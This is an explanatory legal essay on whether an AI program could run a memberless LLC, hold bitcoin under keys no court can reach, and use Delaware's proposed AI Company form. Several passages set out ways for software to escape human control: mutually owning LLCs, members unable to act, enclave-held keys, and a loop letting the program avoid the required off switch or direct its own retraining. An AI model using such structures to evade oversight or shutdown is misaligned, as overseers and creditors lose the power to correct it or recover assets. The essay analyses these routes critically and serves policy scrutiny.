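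Bayern has a fallback for states that require LLCs to have members. The developer forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that puts the program in charge. She makes A a member of B and B a member of A, then withdraws from both. Each company's only member is now the other company, which is a legal person, so the 90-day period never starts.

This would remove people from the companies' internal governance as completely as the original technique does. It could also give the program more power, because an LLC's members can by default amend its operating agreement, so the program could act for each company to rewrite the other's rules. It could use this power to adopt a new type of signature if the old one became unsafe. But an attacker who tricked the program might get it to sign away control of both companies.

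Corporate law restricts this kind of arrangement. In Delaware, if one corporation controls a second, the second cannot vote its shares in the first. Otherwise the first corporation's directors could use those shares to keep themselves in office. Bayern notes that LLC statutes typically have no such ban. He also notes that A and B would not need to vote anyway, because their agreements already defer to the program.

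Scherer seems to accept that this arrangement could work in practice. Bayern quotes him as seeing no provisions that would "obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup." A court might be less accommodating, since two shell companies with no person behind either of them look much like a memberless LLC. The pair is also fragile, because if the state dissolved A over an unpaid fee and A eventually ceased to exist, B would lose its only member and face the same 90-day rule.

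### Members who cannot act

Bayern's other fallback keeps human members but makes it almost impossible for them to interfere. In his most extreme example, an LLC has 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join. Any new business decision or change to the agreement needs the consent of 990 members. Twenty members receive another payment for promising in advance to vote against everything. Eleven refusals are enough to block a change, so the program would be safe even if nine of the 20 broke their promises.

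He also describes a smaller version with four members who support the project and can interfere only if they all agree, so a single loyal member could stop the other three. Even an LLC with one member can have some protection, because the uniform act lets an operating agreement require an outsider's approval, or a condition to be met, before anyone amends it. That condition could presumably be a message signed by the program.

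This keeps the members from running the company, but they still own it. Under the uniform act, any one of them can ask a court to dissolve it, and the operating agreement cannot remove the court's power to do so. Bayern suggests separate contracts in which the members promise not to ask, but a judge might refuse to enforce a promise designed to get around a mandatory rule.

A member who did ask for dissolution would have a difficult case, because judges regard it as a drastic remedy. According to New York Business Divorce's *What's the Purpose of Your LLC?* (2026), a member in New York must show that the management is unable or unwilling to reasonably pursue the company's stated purpose, or that continuing is financially unfeasible. The court usually looks for the purpose in the operating agreement. If the agreement says the purpose is to provide backup storage under the program's direction,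 and the business is profitable, the member would probably lose.

Each member has less reason to sue to dissolve the company when there are more members. Suppose the company has $500,000 left after paying its debts and its agreement does not direct the money elsewhere. If four members held equal shares, each would get $125,000 on dissolution, which is enough to justify a lawsuit. With 1,000 equal members, each would get $500, which would not cover a lawyer's fees. The larger group is therefore safer for the program, although the founder would have to find and pay 1,000 people.

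In his blog summary, Bayern goes further and suggests that one cooperating human would be enough, because that person's formal power to change the agreement makes little difference to whether the entity is viable. He is more convincing in his longer article, where he calls the arrangement fragile because by default a sole member could rewrite the agreement and take the company's gains. An AI system trying to avoid a nominee would still depend on one, and that nominee would own the whole company.

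Bayern also observes that founders could break the rules by naming a false member. Nobody might notice, because the uniform act does not require founders to file operating agreements with the state. This would be dishonest, and it would be least useful when the company needed to enforce its title to assets. If the company sued to recover stolen money, the other side could demand to see the agreement and ask who had authorized the lawsuit.

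### The people a memberless company still needs

The company needs a founder, which according to Bayern (2021) can be any existing human or legal person. A memberless LLC could therefore in principle form another, and only the first would need a human founder. Software can probably complete the filing, as Manfred may have done for Aineko LLC, but it must file on behalf of a legal person.

The uniform act also requires every LLC to keep an office and a registered agent in the state. In New York, the Secretary of State receives lawsuits for every LLC and an additional registered agent is optional, according to an article on JurisPro, a legal directory. Delaware requires a registered agent, and the LLC must give that agent the name and telephone number of a human who can receive messages. The founder could hire the first agent before leaving, but the program would have to find any replacement.

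New York Business Divorce's *Favourite Ltd. v Cico* describes a case decided by such formalities. A Delaware LLC failed to replace its registered agent, and someone later filed a certificate to revive the company without the authority to do so. A New York appellate court therefore dismissed the company's claims against its former managers. A memberless LLC that made the same mistake would find it even harder to show who could sign the certificate.

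States charge LLCs regular fees and can dissolve those that do not pay. This power matters more for a memberless LLC than for an ordinary one, because no member can ask a court to dissolve it. The backup program could earn the money for the fees, but it would need a way to pay in dollars. In 2014 Bayern proposed that states accept autonomous LLCs if they paid a yearly fee, gave courts a digital way to serve lawsuits and obeyed judgments. He noted that this was already close to how states treat LLCs.

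Like a DAO, the company would need a human lawyer in court. Other states usually leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed, so Bayern thinks the technique would work if just one state allowed it. But he accepts that legislatures could stop allowing it. A state that follows the uniform act could do so by adding the 90-day rule to the list of rules that no agreement can change.

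## Would courts recognize a software-run company or its property?

A US court would probably treat a software-run company like any other as long as the state that formed it keeps it registered. But the company would need a human lawyer in any lawsuit, and usually a human witness. If only the software can use the key that controls the company's money, a court might be able to decide who owns the money but not be able to move it.

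*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells Meir Dan-Cohen's hypothetical about an ownerless corporation that fires its employees and gives all management powers to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that this would barely change the corporation's legal status, and that it could still enforce its contracts and property rights and would still have to meet its obligations. No court appears to have tested this, but a company without people would have trouble with the ordinary rules of procedure.

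Suppose the backup program's memberless LLC survives its own statute. It pays a storage seller $20,000 and receives nothing.

### Suing the seller

An LLC can sue in its own name, unlike a partnership under the old common law, where all the partners had to sue in theirs. Bayern argues in *Business Law Beyond Business* that modern statutes let an agreement in effect own property and cause lawsuits to be filed.

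A software-run company would still need a person to file the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993) that a corporation can appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer, and a federal appeals court applied the same rule to a single-member LLC in 2007. Most state courts have a similar rule. Many make an exception for small claims, where a company can send an officer or employee, but the backup LLC has no officers or employees.

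The lawyer also needs a client who can give instructions. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, an organization acts through its "duly authorized constituents", such as officers and employees. The LLC's operating agreement could make a message signed by the program count as an instruction, but a cautious lawyer might refuse to rely on such a message. The seller could also ask the judge to decide whether anyone had authorized the case.

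The $20,000 claim would go to a state court. Federal courts hear this kind of contract dispute only if more than $75,000 is at stake and the two sides are citizens of different states. Even a larger claim might not qualify, because an LLC takes its citizenship from its members, and a memberless LLC arguably has no citizenship. If two LLCs own only each other, each one's citizenship depends on the other's, so the court could not determine either.

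Before trial, the seller can demand testimony from the company. The federal rules, which many states follow, require an organization to name a person to testify on its behalf, and witnesses must swear or affirm that they will tell the truth. The program could hire someone to testify and supply the records, but it could not take the oath itself. If nobody testified, the judge could penalize the LLC, even by dismissing its claim.

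### When the customers sue

Suppose the program loses its customers' files and the customers sue the LLC for $2 million. They would normally deliver the court papers to its registered agent, whose staff would have to pass them on. If the agent has resigned, the 2006 version of the uniform act lets the customers serve the state's Secretary of State instead. The lawsuit can then go ahead even if the program never receives the papers.

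A defendant in federal court usually has 21 days to respond. If the other side proves that it did not, the clerk must enter a default under a rule that Bayern cites. The judge can then decide the damages after hearing only from the customers. The lawyer on retainer that Bayern describes would prevent this, as long as the lawyer remained alive, licensed and paid. A company that missed the deadline could ask the court to reopen the case, but it would need a lawyer for that too.

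The customers would find fraud harder to prove than breach of contract, because fraud requires intent and courts usually look for it in the people who acted for the company. Bayern mentions this problem but leaves it outside his argument. Singapore's highest court dealt with a related question in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after trading software sold ether at about 250 times the market price. One side argued that the other had known of the mistake, so the court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the software. That approach makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules but fits poorly with an AI system whose developer could not have predicted what it would do.

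If the customers win, a court officer can take the judgment to whoever holds the company's assets. A bank can hand over an account balance, an exchange can freeze coins, and a data center can let the officer remove a machine. The LLC then depends on people whom it did not choose and who have no reason to protect it.

The state can also end the company. Under the 2006 uniform act, the Secretary of State can dissolve an LLC that fails to pay its fees or file its annual report and doesn't fix the problem within 60 days of being notified. The LLC can apply for reinstatement within two years. In Delaware, the attorney general can ask a court to cancel an LLC for abusing its powers. If the court agreed, it could appoint a receiver to take over the company's affairs and wind it up.

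Bayern thinks private parties could make a memberless LLC hard to challenge. Since operating agreements are private, an opponent would have to discover the arrangement and prove it. The people behind it could then keep rewriting the agreement during the case. They could also form two LLCs that owned each other in different states, which would complicate the search for evidence. These tactics are less useful to a company that no longer has anyone behind it, because nobody can rewrite the agreement unless it lets the program do so. If the program did rewrite it during a lawsuit, a judge would also have a good reason to appoint a receiver.

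### Is one permissive state enough?

Under the internal affairs rule, the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal matters, such as who its members are, how they vote and when it dissolves. Without the rule, a company that did business in 50 states might have to follow 50 sets of rules about its own meetings.

Bayern relies on *VantagePoint v. Examen*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2005. Examen was a Delaware corporation with strong ties to California. An investor wanted its class of shares to vote separately so it could block a merger, and California law would have allowed that. The court applied Delaware law and denied the separate vote. Bayern concludes that if the courts of even one state accept memberless LLCs, founders can form them there and other states will "almost certainly" recognize them.

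*VantagePoint* is limited evidence because a Delaware court was upholding Delaware law. Recognition would be less certain in a state opposed to memberless companies. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), a California appeals court refused to apply Delaware law to a claim by a chief executive who said his company had forced him out for reporting possible wrongdoing. It held that the internal affairs rule did not apply because California had a vital interest in protecting people who make such reports. A court in one of the four states that have banned AI personhood could reason that its state has a comparable interest.

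The uniform act supports each side in part. A state cannot refuse to register an out-of-state LLC on the ground that the LLC's home state has different laws. But registration does not let the LLC exercise any power that a local LLC could not. Bayern could reply that having no members is part of the company's structure, not a power, which seems the better reading. If the LLC does business in a state without registering, it generally cannot sue in that state's courts until it registers, and registration usually requires another agent.

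The rule also covers less than readers might infer from Bayern's slogan. A customer's claim for lost files, a license to handle other people's money and a tax bill are external matters, so other states can apply their own laws to them. Those states could leave the LLC's structure alone and still require every company that stores data to name a responsible human. Congress could require the same of companies in every state.

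Bayern is probably right that one state would be enough for the company to exist elsewhere, though there would still be limits on what it could do there.

### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

European company laws require humans in roles where LLC law does not. In their 2017 study, Bayern and colleagues found legal forms that software might use in all three countries, but the arrangements were either temporary or dependent on people.

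German writers who accept that a company can temporarily have no members disagree about how that state ends. Some think dissolution starts automatically unless someone resolves to continue the company, while others think it starts only when a temporary director initiates it. Both views assume that a person is available to act. Some writers also object that a permanently memberless company would evade the separate law on foundations. The larger obstacle for software is that only humans can be directors of a German limited company. Bayern and colleagues thought a constitutional challenge to this rule was possible, but that its outcome was hard to predict because Germany's Constitutional Court had recently upheld a similar rule.

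Swiss law rules out Bayern's technique more clearly. A Swiss corporation cannot own all of its own shares, even through a subsidiary, so two companies could not own each other completely. A Swiss corporation also needs at least one human director. Software could make the business decisions, but a court might hold the director liable for them as if they were the director's own. The shareholders could promise to cover the director's losses, which might make it easier to find a director willing to leave the decisions to the software.

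The Swiss foundation is more promising because it never has members. It is a fund dedicated to a purpose, which can be eccentric. A foundation that ran the backup program for the public's benefit would probably be lawful. One that ran it only for the program's own sake might not be, because a foundation needs beneficiaries and software does not qualify. The government requires at least three human trustees and supervises the foundation permanently. This supervision could reduce the risk of dishonesty that an AI system would face with a nominee, but the trustees would still control the money.

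In the United Kingdom, every company needs at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership (LLP) does not. An LLP needs at least two members, which can be companies. Bayern and colleagues suggest that two companies could form an LLP and agree that it will adopt the software's decisions. The LLP would then have no human members, but any British company that is a member would still need a human director.

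Bayern and colleagues also consider a more speculative plan in which both members leave at the same moment. The statute does not automatically end an LLP that has no members. A member who knowingly carries on the business alone for more than six months becomes personally liable for its debts, but under this plan no member would remain to become liable. The LLP would not last long, though, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and with no members to approve its accounts, it would eventually miss enough filings for the registrar to strike it off. They conclude that the safest course is to keep two members.

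These findings do not settle whether a European court would recognize an American memberless LLC. Germany, for example, recognizes US companies under a 1954 treaty. But Bayern and colleagues note that courts in nearly every legal system can refuse to give effect to something that offends public policy, and a German litigant might argue that a company without people conflicts with human dignity.

They also ask what would happen if a government seized such a company's property. A court might protect the company on the grounds that every company has property rights. It might refuse on the grounds that companies have constitutional rights only on behalf of the people in them, and this company has no people. Or it might protect the company's property but deny it rights that seem more human, such as speech intended to influence elections. The last approach is probably the most workable, since few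 people would trade with a company whose assets the state could take freely.

### Who owns what a key controls?

If the backup program has bitcoin but no company, the outcome depends on property law. Most US states have adopted Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model text behind most state commercial law. Article 12 was added in 2022 and applies to electronic records that someone can control, including bitcoin.

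A person controls an asset under Article 12 if they can enjoy substantially all of its benefit, and they alone can stop others from doing so and transfer control. They must also be able to identify themselves as having these powers, but a cryptographic key is enough, without a name. Sharing a power with others, as in a threshold signature, does not necessarily prevent control.

The backup program might lack legal control even if it had every one of these powers, because the code defines a "person" as an individual or an organization. The result would probably be different if an LLC owned the bitcoin, because the LLC is a person, it adopts the program's decisions as its own under its agreement, and the key identifies the LLC.

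Article 12 may do more for the people the program pays. Someone who gives value for bitcoin and obtains control of it in good faith, without notice of anyone else's claim, takes it free of such claims. If the program paid an honest storage seller, its developer could not later demand the coins back by proving they had been hers. A court might first have to decide whether software can make the voluntary transfer this protection requires. A judge would have a practical reason to decide that it can, because taking the coins from an honest seller would make every payment by software risky to accept.

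Control does not decide ownership. Apart from the protection for good-faith buyers, Article 12 leaves that question to other law.

The UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has only one operative section and does not define control. The Law Commission, which proposed the reform, preferred to let judges develop the definition with advice from technical experts. English judges had begun to treat bitcoin as property before the Act. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an insurer had paid hackers about $950,000 in bitcoin to unlock a client's files. Investigators traced 96 bitcoin to an account at the exchange Bitfinex, and the judge issued an order to preserve them. The insurer did not know the hackers' names, but it was a legal person with a claim to the coins, and the exchange was a business that could obey an order.

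A program could not sue a thief who took its bitcoin. Somebody else would have to, perhaps the developer as owner of the program. She might recover the coins, but they would then belong to her. If the program belonged to a UK company that had been dissolved, the company's remaining property would pass to the Crown, but the program could go on spending coins that the Crown legally owned.

### Tornado Cash

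The program could also put its money in a smart contract that nobody can change. In a case about Tornado Cash, a service that makes payments on Ethereum hard to trace, a US appeals court considered whether anyone can own such a contract. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 100 ether, into a pool with other people's money and receives a secret password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw the same sum to a different address. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match withdrawals to deposits.

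The developers could originally change the pool contracts, but in 2020 they permanently gave up this power in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. In 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The sanctions law let the government block "property" in which a foreign person had an interest. Six users sued, including one who had wanted to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers.

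The users won on appeal in November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, and that ownership includes some power to exclude others. He concluded that the unchangeable pools are not property because nobody can stop anyone from using them. The Treasury argued that they were at least contracts or services. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties and that the pools were a tool for providing a service, not a service themselves. He rejected the lower court's comparison of the pools to a vending machine because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

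This reasoning complicates a plan for an AI system to hold a treasury that no human can touch. If nobody can change the contract, an LLC might be unable to claim it as property. The LLC would not necessarily lose title to the coins inside, since the case was about the code and the Treasury had offered licenses to users who wanted their deposits back. But an opponent could quote Willett's statement that nobody controls the ether in the pools. The decision interprets one sanctions statute and binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so other courts could distinguish it fairly easily.

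The ruling would not apply in the same way to a contract with an admin key. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many DAOs keep some control over their networks, so their contracts could count as property. Willett did not decide whether Tornado Cash, which also has a DAO, was an "entity" that the government could sanction.

In its *Notice* (2025), the U.S. Department of the Treasury told the trial court that it had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on March 21, 2025. According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the users still wanted a judgment because nothing stopped the government from listing it again. The judge declared the sanctions unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them, and the deadline for an appeal passed, as Blockworks' *Appeals court grants motion to dismiss in Tornado Cash suit* reports.

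The developers could still be prosecuted. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the founders, on a money-transmitting charge but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the retrial on those two charges will begin on April 26, 2027, and that the judge had not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal. The two charges carry up to 40 years in prison. Storm's prosecution should worry anyone who plans to found a company for an AI system and walk away from it more than the sanctions case reassures them.

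### Orders that nobody can carry out

While the sanctions were in force, the pools kept working, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. Even a lawful order would not have changed this, because no one could have obeyed it.

A similar problem arises when someone has a key and refuses to give it up. In 2021 prosecutors in Kempten, Germany, said they had confiscated more than 1,700 bitcoin from a convicted fraudster but could not spend them without his password. He served his sentence without revealing it. A US judge can jail someone for contempt until they comply, but even that can fail. H. Beatty Chadwick spent 14 years in jail, starting in 1995, for not handing over $2.5 million in a divorce. He said throughout that he no longer had the money.

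If the backup LLC owed its customers $2 million and had $500,000 in bitcoin, a court could order it to pay, and a well-designed program might comply. If the program did not, the court could not jail it, but could put a receiver in charge of the LLC. The receiver could cancel the LLC's contracts and collect its debts. The LLC would still own the bitcoin, but the receiver could not move it, because the Bitcoin network would accept only the program's signature.

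The court would then look for a person who could help. If two of three guardians can replace the program's key, the court could order them to do so. If several companies hold shares of the key, it could order enough of them to sign. If the key is in an enclave that accepts updates from the developer, the court could order her to sign a version that releases the key. The limits of a US court's power to issue this last kind of order are uncertain. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way.

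If there is no such person, the court can order the host to turn off the machine. This would stop the program from spending the money, but if the only copy of the key were on that machine, it might also make the coins permanently unreachable, leaving the customers with nothing. Threatening a shutdown could still work against a program that tries to stay in business, and the customers might accept part of the $500,000 rather than carry out the threat.

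The only remaining way to move the coins would be to change the blockchain itself. A company linked to the computer scientist Craig Wright claimed to have lost the keys to about 111,000 bitcoin, and argued in the English courts that Bitcoin's developers had a duty to write a software change to restore its access. In *Tulip Trading v van der Laan* (2023), the Court of Appeal said the argument deserved a trial, but the company dropped the case the following year, after another judge had found that Wright lied about inventing Bitcoin. Even if a court ordered the developers to write such a change, it would take effect only if most of the network's operators installed it, and many of them are in countries where the court has no power.

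## What would Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company allow?

Delaware's draft bill would create a new entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which could own property and which an AI agent could legally manage. An AIC would always need an owner, who would have to be able to shut the agent down. An AIC could hold legal title to the backup program's bitcoin, which the program itself cannot do, but the AIC's owner could take the profits or close the company.

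### From an essay to a draft bill

In 2023 John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, and the law professor Daniel Gervais published an essay on AI-run companies in *Science*. According to Nay's later summary, they argued that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. They then asked what to do once software began to make contracts and pay suppliers on its own. Bayern had made the legal argument nine years earlier, so their policy question is more directly linked to Delaware's plan.

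In July 2025 Governor Matt Meyer signed a joint resolution to start work on an AI "sandbox", a program in which companies test products under relaxed rules and official supervision. CoastTV listed biotechnology, chemicals, healthcare, financial services and corporate governance among the intended fields. The sandbox itself still "requires actual legislation", according to the Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025).

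The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) then set up a subcommittee under Patrick Callahan to work on the details, and Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez formed a separate group to work out a possible structure. GovTech reported that state representative Krista Griffith, who chairs the commission, told its members that the framework would start with corporate governance but could eventually serve many sectors.

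The proposal's text, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated June 2 and names no sponsor. Spotlight Delaware attributes the proposal to a state committee that had been studying business uses of AI. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argued for it in a July *Fortune* article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*.

Both authors have an interest in the plan. Norm Ai sells AI for legal and compliance work, which AICs would need, and it leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework for working with industry, though this does not show that it wrote the bill. Delaware makes money from registering companies. It has nearly 2.3 million by Quinn's count, and each AIC would pay the state $1,000 a year. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that decides who may form one. The article differs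 from the bill on several points, and the bill's text is the better guide.

### The agent manages and the member owns

Suppose the backup program's developer wants an AIC for it. She cannot apply in her own name, because an applicant must be an entity organized in Delaware and the draft does not count individuals as entities. She therefore forms an ordinary LLC, Backup Holdings, which submits a testing plan, a plan for winding down the test and a list of the laws it wants to be exempt from.

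A committee with ten voting members would normally decide whether to grant an exemption within 30 days. It would include the attorney general, the chief justice of the state's supreme court and the chair of the AI commission, along with lawyers and AI specialists. The committee could not grant an exemption if an agency that enforces one of the listed laws objected.

Once approved, Backup Holdings would form the AIC, become its only member and designate the program as its manager. The program could then order disk space in the AIC's name, and the AIC would own whatever the program bought. The program would have to document every action in a signed record. The statute itself would make the program the company's agent, which is a firmer basis for the program's authority than Bayern's operating agreement. The draft defines "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to a manager, which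 avoids the argument Scherer made from New York's "him or her".

However, an AIC could test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity. Read literally, this definition would let the program store files for a hospital or a shop but not for a family.

The program also could not take anyone to court. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", but under the June draft only the member can start a lawsuit in the AIC's name. If a storage seller kept the program's $20,000, Backup Holdings, as the member, would decide whether to sue. The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but if it took money improperly, only the member could bring the AIC's claim against itself. A court-appointed receiver could perhaps bring that claim during winding up.

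The member could still lawfully withdraw profits whenever the AIC had enough capital left, or dissolve the AIC and keep what remained after paying its debts. A sympathetic member might be able to give up these two powers in the operating agreement, since the draft does not list them among the rules that an agreement cannot change.

The member could also change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", and this power seems to override the agreement. A member who disliked the agent's decisions could retrain it until it made different ones, whereas an ordinary nominee can only disobey its instructions.

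### The money behind the company

The member would have to start the AIC with cash or very short-term securities. Bitcoin would not count, and stablecoins probably would not either. The AIC would then have to remain "adequately capitalized", which means that it:

- can continue as a going concern;
- has enough capital for its type of business;
- can pay its debts as they fall due;
- has assets worth more than its liabilities plus a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets; and
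- holds at least that minimum in cash or short-term securities.

If the minimum were $100,000 and the backup AIC owed suppliers $40,000, it would need more than $140,000 in assets. At least $100,000 of that would have to be in cash or short-term securities, so the program could not spend everything on new servers.

In return for providing the capital, the member would not be liable for the AIC's debts, as with an ordinary LLC. The draft also protects the member against creditors' arguments that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or was acting as the member's agent. This extra protection applies only if the AIC was adequately capitalized when it took the action that caused the harm. If it was not, creditors could make these arguments but would still have to prove one of them.

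Even with enough capital in the AIC, the member would be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft's definition of "willful" includes cases where the member should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The member would also be liable if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, fell outside the AIC's stated purpose. The *Fortune* article omits this last exception, which could matter a great deal for an agent that finds its own opportunities. If the backup program started trading crypto with its spare cash and Backup Holdings did nothing, the LLC might have to pay for the losses.

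The shield may also conflict with the capital rules. Suppose the program loses its business customers' files and the customers claim $2 million. The draft counts contingent liabilities, meaning debts that depend on a future event such as a judgment, but it does not explain how to value them. If this claim counted in full, the AIC would need more than $2.14 million in assets. The member "must" contribute whatever is needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce that duty. On this reading, Backup Holdings would pay for the lost files despite the shield.

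A court could avoid this result by relying on the wording of the liability shield, which protects the member from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". But the section that lets creditors demand contributions would then have little effect. The legislature should settle this before passing the bill, because the answer determines whether a member risks a fixed sum or everything it has.

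### What the agent knows and intends

As the Singapore dispute over trading software showed, fraud and mistake are hard to judge when no human made the decision. The draft would therefore have courts presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. Courts would also presume that the agent intended its own acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen.

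Suppose the program tells a hospital that it keeps copies of the hospital's files in three cities, but its records show copies in only one. Under the presumptions, the AIC knew the statement was false and intended the hospital to rely on it, so the hospital would not need to prove what went on inside the model.

The presumption about knowledge could reach much further than this, because a model trained on much of the public internet can derive an enormous number of facts. If an obscure forum post in its training data described a fault in a certain disk drive, the hospital could argue that the AIC knew about the fault when it bought the drives. The AIC could presumably offer evidence to the contrary, but the draft does not specify how much it would need. The operating agreement must summarize the agent's training, and lawyers would probably dispute that summary.

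The presumption about intent could also hurt an AIC that someone had tricked. If a con artist persuaded the program to approve a payment, as a player once persuaded Freysa, a court would start by presuming that the AIC meant to pay. Courts do not normally let people keep the proceeds of their own fraud, but the presumption might help an innocent third party who had received the money.

These presumptions cover the agent and the AIC but not the member. The hospital might therefore prove fraud against the AIC and still recover no more than the AIC's capital, unless it also showed that Backup Holdings had used the AIC to commit the fraud.

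An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking. The draft takes its meaning of banking from Delaware's corporation law, where the term broadly covers taking deposits and issuing notes that circulate as money. That law does not treat ordinary lending as banking, so an AIC could probably lend its own funds. It is less clear whether an AIC could issue a stablecoin, since a token that people spend like money resembles a circulating note. The ban would not prevent an AIC from being a bank's customer.

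### No room for a memberless company

Bayern's technique depends on the founder leaving, but under the Delaware General Assembly draft, an AIC would dissolve as soon as it had no member. It would not get the 90-day grace period that many LLCs have, and the operating agreement could not change this rule. A company that was a member would automatically lose its membership if it dissolved or went bankrupt.

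The draft also blocks Bayern's other methods. One AIC cannot be the member of another, so two AICs could not own each other. An AIC can have only one member, so a founder could not recruit 1,000 passive members. The sole member must transfer its whole interest or none, and a transfer to anyone ineligible is void.

Every AIC would need a registered agent with a Delaware office where a human officer, director or manager is generally present during business hours. The agent would also have to serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs. These requirements would make it difficult for software to set up its own registered agent.

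A stricter rule requires the applicant to swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent when the test ends, or earlier if officials revoke permission. The developer could not truthfully swear to this if the agent ran in enclaves on rented servers that only the agent could locate. An AI system that had escaped its owner's control by technical means would therefore be ineligible for the legal form.

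The Secretary of State could revoke permission and order an AIC dissolved on reasonable grounds to believe that its member was harming the state's interests. The member could appeal to the committee that the Secretary chairs, but the draft provides no further appeal to a court. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that officials can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC. The June text also allows this, but the Secretary could order dissolution without going to the court.

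### A Delaware LLC as the owner

The draft requires the AIC to have an owner but does not require that owner to have a human owner. During the sandbox, the AIC's owner, or member, must be an entity, and a Delaware LLC qualifies. Founders might therefore apply Bayern's technique to the LLC that owns the AIC instead of to the AIC itself.

The simplest attempt, having the developer withdraw from Backup Holdings and leave it memberless, would probably fail. Delaware's LLC law would most likely dissolve Backup Holdings after 90 days, and the AIC would then lose its member and dissolve as well.

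She might do better to transfer Backup Holdings to a memberless LLC in a state that follows the uniform act, where Bayern's argument is stronger. Backup Holdings would then have a member, and the AIC would have Backup Holdings. The chain would depend on a court accepting the memberless LLC at the top.

A loop like Bayern's pair of LLCs would avoid even that. The developer could give Backup Holdings to the AIC, so that the two companies owned each other. The ban on one AIC owning another would not apply, because Backup Holdings is an LLC. As the AIC's manager, the program could make the AIC's decisions as owner of Backup Holdings. It could then decide whether to sue a seller, pay out profits or retrain itself. The draft's wording does not clearly forbid this, because it restricts transfers of the AIC but not of the company that owns it.

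The registered agent must still have the name and contact details of a "member representative", a human who acts for the member, and the committee needs a human contact too. Neither has to own anything, so the program could pay someone to do both jobs. The off switch would be harder to arrange, because if the program controlled Backup Holdings, the LLC could terminate the program only if the program cooperated, unless an outsider also had that power.

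The committee would be very unlikely to approve an applicant with no human owner. It can set conditions and add eligibility rules, and the Secretary can inspect the member's records. The developer would need approval before making the change, and officials who found out it had gone ahead without approval could revoke permission immediately. Even if nobody noticed, the test could last at most 24 months.

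The LLC therefore reopens the gap in theory, but an AI system would gain little by using it. A system that already had a memberless LLC that courts accepted would not need an AIC, which would add state supervision and an off switch.

The gap is probably more useful to ordinary companies that want to limit their losses. A large firm could place an LLC with few assets between itself and an AIC. The duty to add capital would then fall on the LLC, which could not pay. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalized when they apply, but the draft does not clearly require them to stay that way. The drafters could fix both problems by requiring a human or an operating business to be at the top of the chain and to provide a guarantee.

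### Accountability and secrecy

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal form makes an AI agent answerable because it gives injured people a defined target for lawsuits and damages. An ordinary LLC run by an agent, like those formed through Meow, already does this. The AIC adds the required capital, the signed records and the presumptions about knowledge and intent. A customer who wins a judgment against an ordinary LLC may find its account empty, while an AIC's customer would at least have the minimum capital to claim against, unless the company had already spent it in breach of the rules.

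They also argue that if the United States does not offer a suitable legal form, autonomous commerce will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. The AIC seems unlikely to attract the systems that would worry people most, because someone who wants an agent that nobody can stop will not swear to the state that they can terminate it. The argument works better for cautious businesses, which might choose a supervised form in Delaware over a looser one in the Marshall Islands. If enough of them did, suppliers might start to question agents that were not registered anywhere.

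Not all corporate lawyers have taken the idea seriously. *Alternative Entities* (2026), a post on a corporate-law blog, suggested that people might look back on the proposal as the moment when the AI craze "jumped the shark".

The more substantial criticism concerns secrecy. Quinn reports that the draft would exempt many records from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. The exemption would cover anything regulators obtain from applicants and participants while running the program, including test reports. Regulators could share these records with other agencies, foreign supervisors and grand juries, but the public would have no right to see them. Participants generally could not publish the results of official investigations into them either.

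The public would still get some information. An AIC's certificate of formation would name its member and describe its business. Each AIC would have to tell its counterparties how to complain and that it was part of a temporary test that the state did not endorse. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the end of the last test, but interim reports would be optional. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the aim as testing these companies "in daylight". Under the current draft, regulators would see a good deal, but everyone else might wait years to learn what had gone wrong. Some secrecy is reasonable for code and business plans, but it is harder to justify for complaints and investigation results.

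James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on October 26, 2026, to request documents about the AIC, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The title of his press release, which Targeted News Service carried, refers to a "Potential for Harm" and a "Lack of Transparency". Delaware does not appear to have published a reply.

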